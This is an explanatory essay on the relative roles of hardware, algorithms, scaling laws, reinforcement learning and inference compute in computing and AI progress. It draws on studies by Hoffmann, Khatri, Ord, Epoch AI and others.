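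His best example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. It took an hour around 1990 and all night in 2000, on a far faster machine, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than read speed. If a disk holds 100 times as much data and the computer reads it 10 times as fast, reading everything takes 10 times as long, however fast the processor is. AI chips have a similar problem with memory.

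Many methods need more than twice as many steps for a problem twice as large, which limits how much they gain from faster hardware. Suppose a computer becomes 1,000 times as fast. If a method's steps grow in proportion to the problem's size n, the computer can handle a problem 1,000 times as large in the same time. If the steps grow as n², the problem can be only about 32 times as large, and if they grow as n³, 10 times. If the steps double with each added item, the computer can handle only about ten more items. A better method can therefore increase the size of problem a computer can handle by more than decades of faster chips would.

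### Kurzweil's reply, and the exchange with Allen

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, had forecast that exponential growth in computing would lead to machine intelligence beyond the human level in about 2045, an event he calls the Singularity. He answered Lanier first on Edge and then at greater length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He pointed out that software that lands aircraft and monitors patients in intensive care almost never breaks down. Programs responded slowly, he argued, because vendors kept adding functions, and faster chips would soon remove the delays if users froze the functions.

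Kurzweil also compared speech recognition programs from 1985 and 2000. The 1985 program cost $5,000, recognized a thousand words and needed three hours of training on the user's voice. The 2000 program cost $50, recognized a hundred thousand words and needed five minutes. That comparison mixes better methods with faster computers. His examples from numerical computing count operations, so they show the effect of better methods alone. To split a signal of 1,024 samples into its frequencies, the direct method takes 1,024 × 1,024 multiplications, or about a million. The fast Fourier transform of 1965 reuses partial results and takes 512 × 10, or about 5,000, which is roughly 200 times fewer. For one class of physics equations, mathematicians cut the number of operations 300,000-fold between 1945 and 1985, an efficiency gain of about 38% a year.

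Kurzweil's view of programming itself was closer to Brooks's than the tone of the debate suggests. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every year. Doubling every six years multiplies productivity by 3.2 in a decade, well short of the tenfold gain that Brooks had said no single invention would bring.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves reopened the argument in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long passages from both sides. Allen and Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's trends were not physical laws and would "work until they don't". They argued that running existing software faster would not be enough, and that smarter software would require a scientific understanding of human cognition, which researchers had barely begun to develop.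 They also expected a "complexity brake", meaning that each advance in understanding the brain reveals more that researchers still have to explain.

Kurzweil replied that individual technologies reach their limits but the broader trend continues, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the genome that specifies it compresses to only tens of millions of bytes. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, added that Allen seemed not to have read the book he was criticizing. The genome argument is weak because a short description can still be very hard to find. Many encryption keys are only 32 bytes long, and knowing this doesn't help anyone guess one.

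*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, says Allen considered three routes to the necessary software. Researchers could understand the brain, copy it, or build an equivalent from scratch, and Allen thought all three would take until after 2045. AI Impacts objected that he offered only qualitative judgments, and that slow progress toward a distant goal doesn't show that researchers will miss a particular date. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the group's analysis of Kurzweil's book, traced the dispute to disagreement over how fast the understanding needed to produce software was growing.

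Kurzweil and Allen were both wrong about how AI software would improve. Developers have built capable systems by training neural networks on data, without a theory of cognition. Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain's methods region by region and to have detailed models of the whole brain within about twenty years. Allen expected the lack of such a theory to hold software back. Brooks's argument has proved more accurate, but it applies to less of the work because developers don't write out the steps a neural network carries out, although they still have to decide what counts as a good answer.

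### How much hardware ordinary code wastes

Wirth's complaint implies that programs leave much of the available hardware unused. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) measured how much in one simple case, multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on a machine with 18 processor cores. The textbook method takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiply-and-add steps. The researchers began with a few lines of Python, which is easy to write but slow to run, and rewrote the program in stages.

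| Version | Seconds | Gain over the version above | Gain over Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | | |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 4.4 | 47 |
| C, with loops shared among the cores | 70 | 7.8 | 366 |
| Matrices divided into small blocks | 3.8 | 18.4 | 6,727 |
| Compiler told to use vector units | 1.1 | 3.5 | 23,224 |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 | 2.7 | 62,806 |

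The running time fell from seven hours to less than half a second. Python is slow because an interpreter reads each instruction as the program runs and checks what kind of data it has before doing any arithmetic. Java reduces that overhead, and C nearly eliminates it because a compiler translates the program into machine instructions in advance. Switching from Python to Java and then to C made the program 47 times as fast.

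The remaining factor of about 1,300 came from adapting the program to the hardware. Splitting the loops among all 18 cores put them all to work, but they spent much of their time waiting for numbers from memory. Dividing the matrices into small blocks let each core finish with the numbers in its nearby fast memory before fetching more, which gave the largest gain of any single step. The rest came from using vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once.

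Every version does the same multiplications, so the 60,000-fold gain comes from using the chip more fully. The Python version reached less than a thousandth of 1% of the machine's peak speed, and the final one reached about 40%. Since clock speeds stopped rising, designers have been adding cores, fast memory and vector units, and a program that doesn't use them gains almost nothing from the extra transistors.

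Programmers can get a gain like this only once. The program now runs at 40% of peak speed, so further tuning could make it at most 2.5 times faster. Matrix multiplication is an unusually regular task, and few programs could gain nearly as much. AI developers already had most of this gain, because although they often write in Python, their code does the multiplication by calling libraries that specialists have tuned to each chip.

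### Old programs on new machines

Running old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines helps separate the effects of hardware and software, which anecdotes about slow laptops can't do because both changed at once. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran this test on programs that solve the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT solver receives a logical formula and looks for an assignment of true or false to each variable that makes the whole formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so trying them all quickly becomes impossible as n grows.

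Solvers improved mainly by learning from failed guesses. When a series of guesses leads to a contradiction, the program works out which ones caused it and adds a rule that excludes that combination for the rest of the search. This technique became dominant in the late 1990s, and programmers have refined it since, for example by simplifying formulas before the search and discarding rules that don't help.

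Fichte and colleagues tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They ran all six on a 1999 computer with a 467-megahertz processor and on a 2019 computer with a 2.6-gigahertz processor. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas.

| Solver | Formulas solved on the 1999 computer | Formulas solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
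| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the old solvers solved 80 formulas on the new computer, while the new solvers solved 94 on the old computer, so better software helped slightly more than better hardware. Twenty years of hardware improvements let Grasp solve only three more formulas.

Hardware and software also helped each other. On average, old solvers on the old computer solved 53 formulas. Replacing only the computer added 27, replacing only the solvers added 41, and replacing both added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Software's share of the progress therefore depends on the order of the upgrades. It accounts for 41 of the 138 if upgraded before the computer, and for 111 if upgraded afterward. Programmers had also fitted the newer solvers to newer machines. MapleSat19, for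 example, was the weakest of the modern solvers on the 1999 computer and the strongest on the 2019 one.

Several choices in the test affect the result. The 200 formulas came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers had since tuned their solvers on this set, which probably favored the new programs. The three old solvers already learned from dead ends, so the test doesn't measure the gain from introducing that technique. Fichte and colleagues excluded solvers that use several cores at once because the 1999 machine had no comparable hardware, so many of the newer chip's transistors went unused. They warned that the result might not carry over to other formulas or solvers.

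Optimization programs show a similar pattern over the same two decades. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when both the goal and the limits are simple sums. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, to be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers* (Koch et al., 2022) compared solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020. Better hardware had made them about 20 times as fast. Better algorithms had added a further factor of about 9 for linear programs and about 50 for mixed-integer ones, for total speedups of roughly 180 and 1,000.

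Over nineteen years, those factors come to about 17% a year for hardware, 12% for linear programming algorithms and 23% for mixed-integer ones. Transistor counts, doubling every two years, would have risen more than 700-fold, so the speedup from hardware was only a small fraction of that growth. Koch and colleagues found that gains varied enormously from problem to problem. They thought their averages understated the progress in algorithms, because modern solvers finish in seconds some problems that the old ones could not finish in any reasonable time, and the speedup on those problems cannot be measured.

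Koch and colleagues' ninefold average for linear programming is a much better guide to the typical case than the far larger gain often cited in arguments about algorithms, which comes from a single problem. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes a 2010 report in which the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology said that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processors. The council's example was a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold gain. Processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms about 43,000, which means algorithms doubled in speed every year. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had used the problem to illustrate how far solvers had come.

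### How uneven the gains are

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning, which reduces the risk of generalizing from one success. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. They mostly came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over several years.

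The individual figures are rougher than that summary suggests. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. A 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57% against the weaker player. Grace attributed around half of this gain to hardware, though the estimates were noisy. Solvers in SAT competitions improved by only 5% to 15% a year, while some mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every year. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but available computing power rose about ten-thousandfold in that time, and Grace could not tell how much of the growth came from better methods. The sample is also biased toward success, because people had often singled out areas such as mixed-integer programming for their large improvements.

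Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT avoided much of this bias in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) by collecting algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,000 research papers. They grouped these into 113 families, each containing the known algorithms for one problem, such as sorting a list. They compared formulas for how many steps each algorithm needs in the worst case on a problem of size n, rather than timing programs. They converted each family's improvement into an average yearly rate and compared it with the rate at which computers had become faster.

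Simple sorting methods take about n² steps to sort n items, and the best general ones take about n × log₂ n. The better methods need about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and about 33 million times fewer for a billion.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% a year |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% a year |
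| 1 billion | 43% | 28% a year |

About half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved enough to change which problems people could solve. Progress was also irregular, which the yearly averages don't show. A family may improve sharply once and then not again for decades, sometimes because no further improvement is possible. For example, a method that sorts by comparing pairs of items needs at least about n × log₂ n comparisons in the worst case, and programmers reached that limit in the 1940s.

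Counting steps leaves out the differences measured in the matrix example, since two programs with the same step count can differ 60,000-fold in running time. Some methods with excellent step-count formulas are also too cumbersome to use. The solver tests include these practical effects but cover far fewer problems. Despite their different methods, these studies all find that algorithms for well-defined problems have often improved about as fast as hardware, though the rates vary very widely.

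Wirth and Lanier were describing a different kind of program. A SAT formula from 2009 is the same task on any machine, so a solver that finishes it sooner is better, and researchers hold contests to measure this. An office program has no fixed task, and its users stop noticing extra speed once delays fall below a threshold, which Brooks put at about a tenth of a second. Below that, a vendor gains nothing by making a menu open faster but may win customers by adding a feature, so vendors use faster hardware to add features until the delay becomes annoying again. Kurzweil thought those features were worth the wait and Wirth thought most of them weren't, but both described programs whose features had used up the gains from faster hardware.

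## How added compute improves a trained model

Faster chips make a neural network run faster, and they also let developers use more compute to train it. With ten times the compute, a developer can train a network with more weights on more text. The larger network usually predicts text better and succeeds at some tasks that the smaller one fails, even if the training code has hardly changed. A spreadsheet program from 1995, by contrast, runs faster on a modern processor but gives the same answers.

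Brooks argued that computers improved so quickly because they contain many copies of the same elements, while every part of a program is different. Neural networks, however, are programs made of many copies of the same element. A developer can make one ten times larger by changing a few numbers, and training sets the added weights.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He thought the ultimate reason was Moore's law, or more broadly the exponential fall in the cost of computation.

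The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Programs beat top Go players about twenty years later by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. In the 1970s, statistical methods won a speech recognition competition against programs that contained hand-coded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

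Sutton explained why researchers kept making the mistake of building human knowledge into their systems. Available compute hardly changes over the few years of a typical project, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to get a better result. Over a longer period, compute grows enormously, and the hand-built parts stop bringing gains and can get in the way of methods that would use the added compute well.

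Sutton chose fields in which the lesson had already held, so his examples don't show how far it extends. The economist Brad DeLong raised this objection in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), accepting that scale keeps winning but asking within what range of problems. Chess and Go are unusually favorable cases because their rules are precise and the result of a game measures success exactly. A computer can therefore generate training data by playing as many games as it has time for. It can't generate the outcomes of medical treatments or company mergers this way, so progress there may have to wait for people to collect data.

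Language models partly avoided this limit because people had already written trillions of words, but faster chips don't add to that text. The lesson is well supported for fields with plentiful data or a fast, exact way to score results. Sutton's examples give little evidence about other fields.

### What pretraining compute buys

Researchers can measure the effect of extra compute on pretraining because pretraining has a precise score, called the loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss at that position is −ln p. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. The pretraining loss is the average over a large amount of text.

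A team at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find out how this loss depends on size and data. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion weights and read from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted the results with a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

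Compute enters through a second formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations in the training run. For each token, each weight takes part in about six operations, a multiplication and an addition when the network makes its prediction and four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. With C fixed, using more weights means training on less text. The loss is lowest when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β, because at that point shifting a little compute between weights and text doesn't lower the loss. Since α and β are nearly equal, the best N and the best D both grow roughly as the square root of compute. Earlier developers had put most of their added compute into weights, and shifting compute from weights to text improved models without any extra compute.

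The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were somewhat off because their fitting program stopped before it reached the best values, and rounding the exponents added to the error. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered 240 of the results from the colors of a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The refitted formula implies an optimum of about 20 tokens per weight, which matches the other two methods that DeepMind had used, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

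With the corrected constants, the best model at each level of compute comes out as follows.

| Training operations | Weights | Training tokens | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.143 | 1.960 |
| 10²⁵ | 310 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.095 | 1.912 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 0.063 | 1.880 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 34% of the loss above the floor, but the improvement per added operation shrinks quickly. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations lowers the loss by 0.048. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ takes ten times as many added operations and lowers it by only 0.032, so each added operation in the second step lowers the loss by about a fifteenth as much, on average, as one in the first.

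Halving a model's loss above the floor takes about 49 times as much compute. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate a 49-fold increase takes about two and a half years. If training compute grew only as fast as the amount of compute a dollar buys, 1.3-fold a year, the same increase would take about fifteen years.

These figures are a long extrapolation, since a run of 10²⁶ operations is at least 2,000 times as large as any run used in the fit. The floor E also has a standard error of 0.03, half the predicted excess at 10²⁶, so the total loss is less certain than the rate at which the excess falls. The advice on how to divide compute between weights and text has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found it robust under changed conditions.

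The largest run in the table is fairly close to current practice. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

A lower loss means the model predicts text better, but the formula doesn't show which tasks the model will be able to do as a result. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

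### When text runs short

Under the scaling law, a model needs data as well as compute, and compute can only partly replace data. Suppose a developer has only 1.7 trillion tokens and raises compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations by adding weights alone. The loss above the floor falls from 0.143 to 0.084, compared with 0.063 if the text had grown too. With the same text, adding more weights can never bring that loss below 0.069, the scaling law's term for limited data.

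Larger training runs need much more text. On the corrected formula, the best model for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, would train on about 670 trillion tokens, some forty times as many as the best model at 10²⁶. The formula assumes fresh text, because DeepMind's models never had to train on the same passage twice. It doesn't cover what developers can do when they run short, such as repeating text, generating more with models, or paying for better data. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues name data and energy as bottlenecks that could slow AI progress or bring it to a plateau before 2030.

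OpenAI raised pretraining compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. The company's pretraining then barely improved from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Nearly all its progress in that period came from later stages of training and from longer reasoning. Pretraining has improved sharply again since GPT-5.3. OpenAI mainly credits long-term investment in research and compute, the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, so the recovery doesn't show how much compute would have achieved by itself. But it does show that pretraining could still improve after almost three flat years.

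### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

RL uses compute differently, because the model learns by comparing its own scored attempts. Suppose a model tries a math problem 16 times and gets it right four times. The average score is 0.25. Each correct attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it, and those differences determine how training adjusts the weights. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the compute used to produce them.

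Most RL compute used to go into individual recipes that nobody could compare at scale. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on a systematic comparison. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 53,000 math problems with checkable answers, going through the set repeatedly. At intervals they tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

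pass rate = P₀ + (Pₘₐₓ − P₀) / (1 + (Cₘᵢ_d/C)^s)

P₀ is the pass rate before RL, and P_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C is the compute spent on RL, C_mid is the amount that gives the model half of its possible gain, and s sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Khatri and colleagues found s to be about 2 for their best recipe. With that value, a model has made 80% of its possible gain at twice the midpoint compute, 94% at four times, and 99% at ten times, after which more compute adds almost nothing. The curve is also predictable. When they fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of one run and then extended the run to 100,000 hours, the pass rate stayed close to the forecast.

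The ceiling depends on how developers train the model. Some changes, such as the order of the training problems, mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling, while others moved the ceiling. In the researchers' early recipe, calculating the last layer of the network in 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. AI chips get much of their speed from using shorter numbers, but rounding errors can evidently matter in RL, though the change made little difference to the same model once the researchers had adopted their full recipe. Letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the final result. Some recipes that looked better after a small amount of compute were worse after a large amount, so a developer who compares them using little compute may choose the wrong one.

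Once a poor training recipe plateaus, ten times the compute improves a model less than a better recipe does. This is awkward for anyone who reads Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" as advice simply to add compute. Sutton could reply that the better recipe is still a general method, and that his claim was only about methods that keep improving with scale, but somebody has to find those methods.

A larger pretrained model also raises the limit on what RL can achieve. Khatri and colleagues ran their recipe on a much bigger model, which overtook the small one with a sixth of the RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also reports that, among models given equal amounts of RL, those with lower pretraining loss performed better, and that this link grew tighter as the amount of RL increased. Compute used for pretraining therefore also improves the results of RL,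 and a plateau in RL for one model needn't apply to its successor.

### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known case against relying on RL in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (late 2025). He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 fits this estimate, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

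Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Two earlier estimates suggested that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or three tenfold increases. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same improvement, matching one GPT-sized jump takes six, or about a million times as much RL compute.

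One reason is that RL gives the model little information to learn from. In pretraining, every token of text shows the model what it should have predicted. In RL, the model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimated that RL provides between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining, in an earlier essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

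Developers could nevertheless scale up RL at first without adding much to total training compute, because they started with so little of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, or about 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord read a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI as showing that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before developers could no longer scale up RL with so little added compute.

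In the S-shaped formula, with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, Ord's rule corresponds to an s of about 0.3. Khatri and colleagues found an s of 2, at which going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times the compute. Much of this enormous difference probably comes from the setting. Khatri and colleagues repeatedly trained a small model on one set of problems, while OpenAI's charts cover far larger models whose training the company has not described. RL could disappoint developers in either case, because scores on a steep curve soon hit the ceiling, and scores on a shallow one keep rising but soon require more compute than developers can afford.

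In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI answered that the evidence behind the 10,000-fold figure is thin, because Ord had to read slopes from a handful of points on charts with little or no labeling of the compute axis. Better methods can also make the curve steeper. The best recipe of Khatri and colleagues produced a curve more than twice as steep as a standard recipe did, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economize on RL while it was a tiny part of the total cost, and developers have since built better and more varied training tasks.

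Epoch AI's criticism casts more doubt on the number than on the direction of the argument. Nobody outside the companies has good measurements of how RL scales in frontier models, and a rule based on two generations of one company's models could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But Ord's arithmetic about the cost of a tenfold increase doesn't depend on that rule. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the two have to compete for the same chips.

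The record since 2024 shows that RL has improved models so far. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Growth sped up at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and RL. This can't settle whether RL stopped giving large gains for little compute when Ord expected, because OpenAI's newer models also had better pretraining. The recovery in pretraining does count against his broader worry that developers might be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's pretraining curve may be an artifact of measurement.

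### Longer reasoning and its price

Extra compute at inference can improve a model's answers without changing its weights. Each token takes one pass through the network, and a pass does a roughly fixed amount of calculation, so a model that has to answer immediately must do all the work in a few passes. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it gets many more passes and can use the earlier steps in the later ones. Developers can also have a model produce many answers and pick the best, which works well when answers are easy to check. Bengio and colleagues report especially large gains from longer reasoning in mathematics, software engineering and science.

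RL and longer reasoning are hard to separate, because RL teaches a model to use the extra steps. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6, which did not reason at length, with its successor, Sonnet 3.7, which did. When their answers were the same length, 3.7 was only slightly better. Most of its gain came from chains of reasoning about 30 times as long. RL had added perhaps 1% to the cost of training, but the full improvement required about 30 times the inference compute for every answer.

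A developer pays for training once and for inference with every answer. Suppose training a model costs $100 million and a short answer costs one cent. A billion short answers cost $10 million. If each answer needs 30 times the compute, a billion cost $300 million, three times as much as training.

Ord cites estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes 1,000 times the inference compute. As a rough comparison, if a developer spends T on training and S on answers, the increase in training adds 99T and the increase in inference adds 999S. The two are equal when S is about a tenth of T. A model trained with a hundred times the compute has about ten times the weights, so each answer costs more, but this barely changes the result. Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so training would be by far the cheaper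 way to make every answer that much better.

In practice, few answers need long reasoning. A user can request long reasoning for one hard problem and short answers for everything else, without waiting for the next training run. Added compute is therefore better used at inference for rare, valuable tasks and in training for abilities that everybody uses.

Extra reasoning also increases the compute needed per solved problem. If a hundredfold increase raises a model's success rate from 20% to 80%, the compute per solved problem rises 25-fold, from 5 units to 125. Extra reasoning also doesn't help with every problem. Ord points out that some combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80%, and Epoch AI notes that RL has enabled models to do some tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference.

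However, the price of a given level of ability falls quickly, which is Epoch AI's main reply to Ord on this point. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December 2025. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that.

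Cheaper chips account for only about 1.3-fold of the five- to tenfold yearly fall in the cost of matching an older model on benchmarks. Developers also train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and reduce the calculation needed for each token. Epoch AI expects these methods to have limits too, since models below some size may not be able to act as capable general agents. Small models trained by imitation also seem to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. If so, the cost of matching an older model in ordinary use has fallen more slowly than five- to tenfold a year.

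Prices fall for existing abilities, but users who want the newest ones still pay the opening price. People disagree about how much of recent progress depended on paying more. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* that most of it probably did not. A reader of that post proposed comparing how fast the cost of inference doubles with how fast the length of the tasks that models complete doubles. If costs grow no faster than task length, a model costs about the same for each hour of human work it replaces, and longer tasks cost more mainly because they contain more work. If costs grow faster, part of the progress comes from spending more on compute, and at some point a person would do the job for less.

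## How the software share of AI progress is estimated

Developers usually train a new AI model with more compute than its predecessor and with better methods and data. Benchmark scores reflect both changes, so researchers estimate how much the extra compute should have improved the model and attribute the rest of the improvement to software. Economists measure productivity growth the same way. They calculate how much of a country's economic growth comes from additional workers and machines and call the remainder productivity growth, although it also contains every error in their figures for output, workers and machines.

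### Effective compute

OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, to an adjustment for inflation. A given amount of compute could achieve more in 2019 than in 2012, just as a dollar buys different amounts in different years.

Because the two factors multiply, analysts divide the growth on a log scale:

software's share = ln s / (ln s + ln c)

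Here s is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and c is the yearly growth in physical compute. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a deliberately conservative estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and estimates that physical compute grows about fourfold. That leaves a factor of 2.5 for software, or about 40% of the growth. Analysts broadly agree on c, at least for the largest models, but their estimates of s range from less than 2 to about 60.

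### Matching one image classifier

The most direct way to measure s is to fix a result and track how much compute developers need to reach it as methods improve. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this with AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their retrained AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They then trained later networks, mostly from existing open-source code, until each one matched AlexNet, and counted the operations this took.

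EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations to train than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. Training efficiency doubled about every 16 months between the two models, or grew roughly 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law at its original rate would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

The result depends somewhat on how the researchers ran the test. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. For every network except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the weights adjusted during training, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. They still thought the 44-fold estimate was probably too low, because the comparison starts from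 a network that had already succeeded. No earlier system had matched AlexNet, and scaling one up until it did might have taken an enormous amount of compute.

One classifier is also a narrow basis for a claim about AI in general. In translation, a 2017 network matched a 2014 one with 61 times less compute, a much faster improvement than in the AlexNet test. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to more than a hundred image classifiers and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 4 to 25 months, which includes the 16 months from the AlexNet test.

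Hernandez and Brown also made an early estimate of effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. Software's share of that growth is about 20%, because physical compute was growing about eightfold a year. The same efficiency gain would have made up a larger share if physical compute had grown more slowly.

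### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Language models have no equivalent of AlexNet that researchers kept matching year after year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with their sizes, the amount of text they were trained on, and their loss on three standard sets of text. They modified the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted, so that weights and text become more effective over time:

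L = A/(N × e^(g×t))^α + B/(D × e^(h×t))^β

As before, N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The variable t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which each weight and each token became more useful. Compute is proportional to N × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the combined rate g + h. The researchers left out the floor E because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each one predicted results for models left out of the fit.

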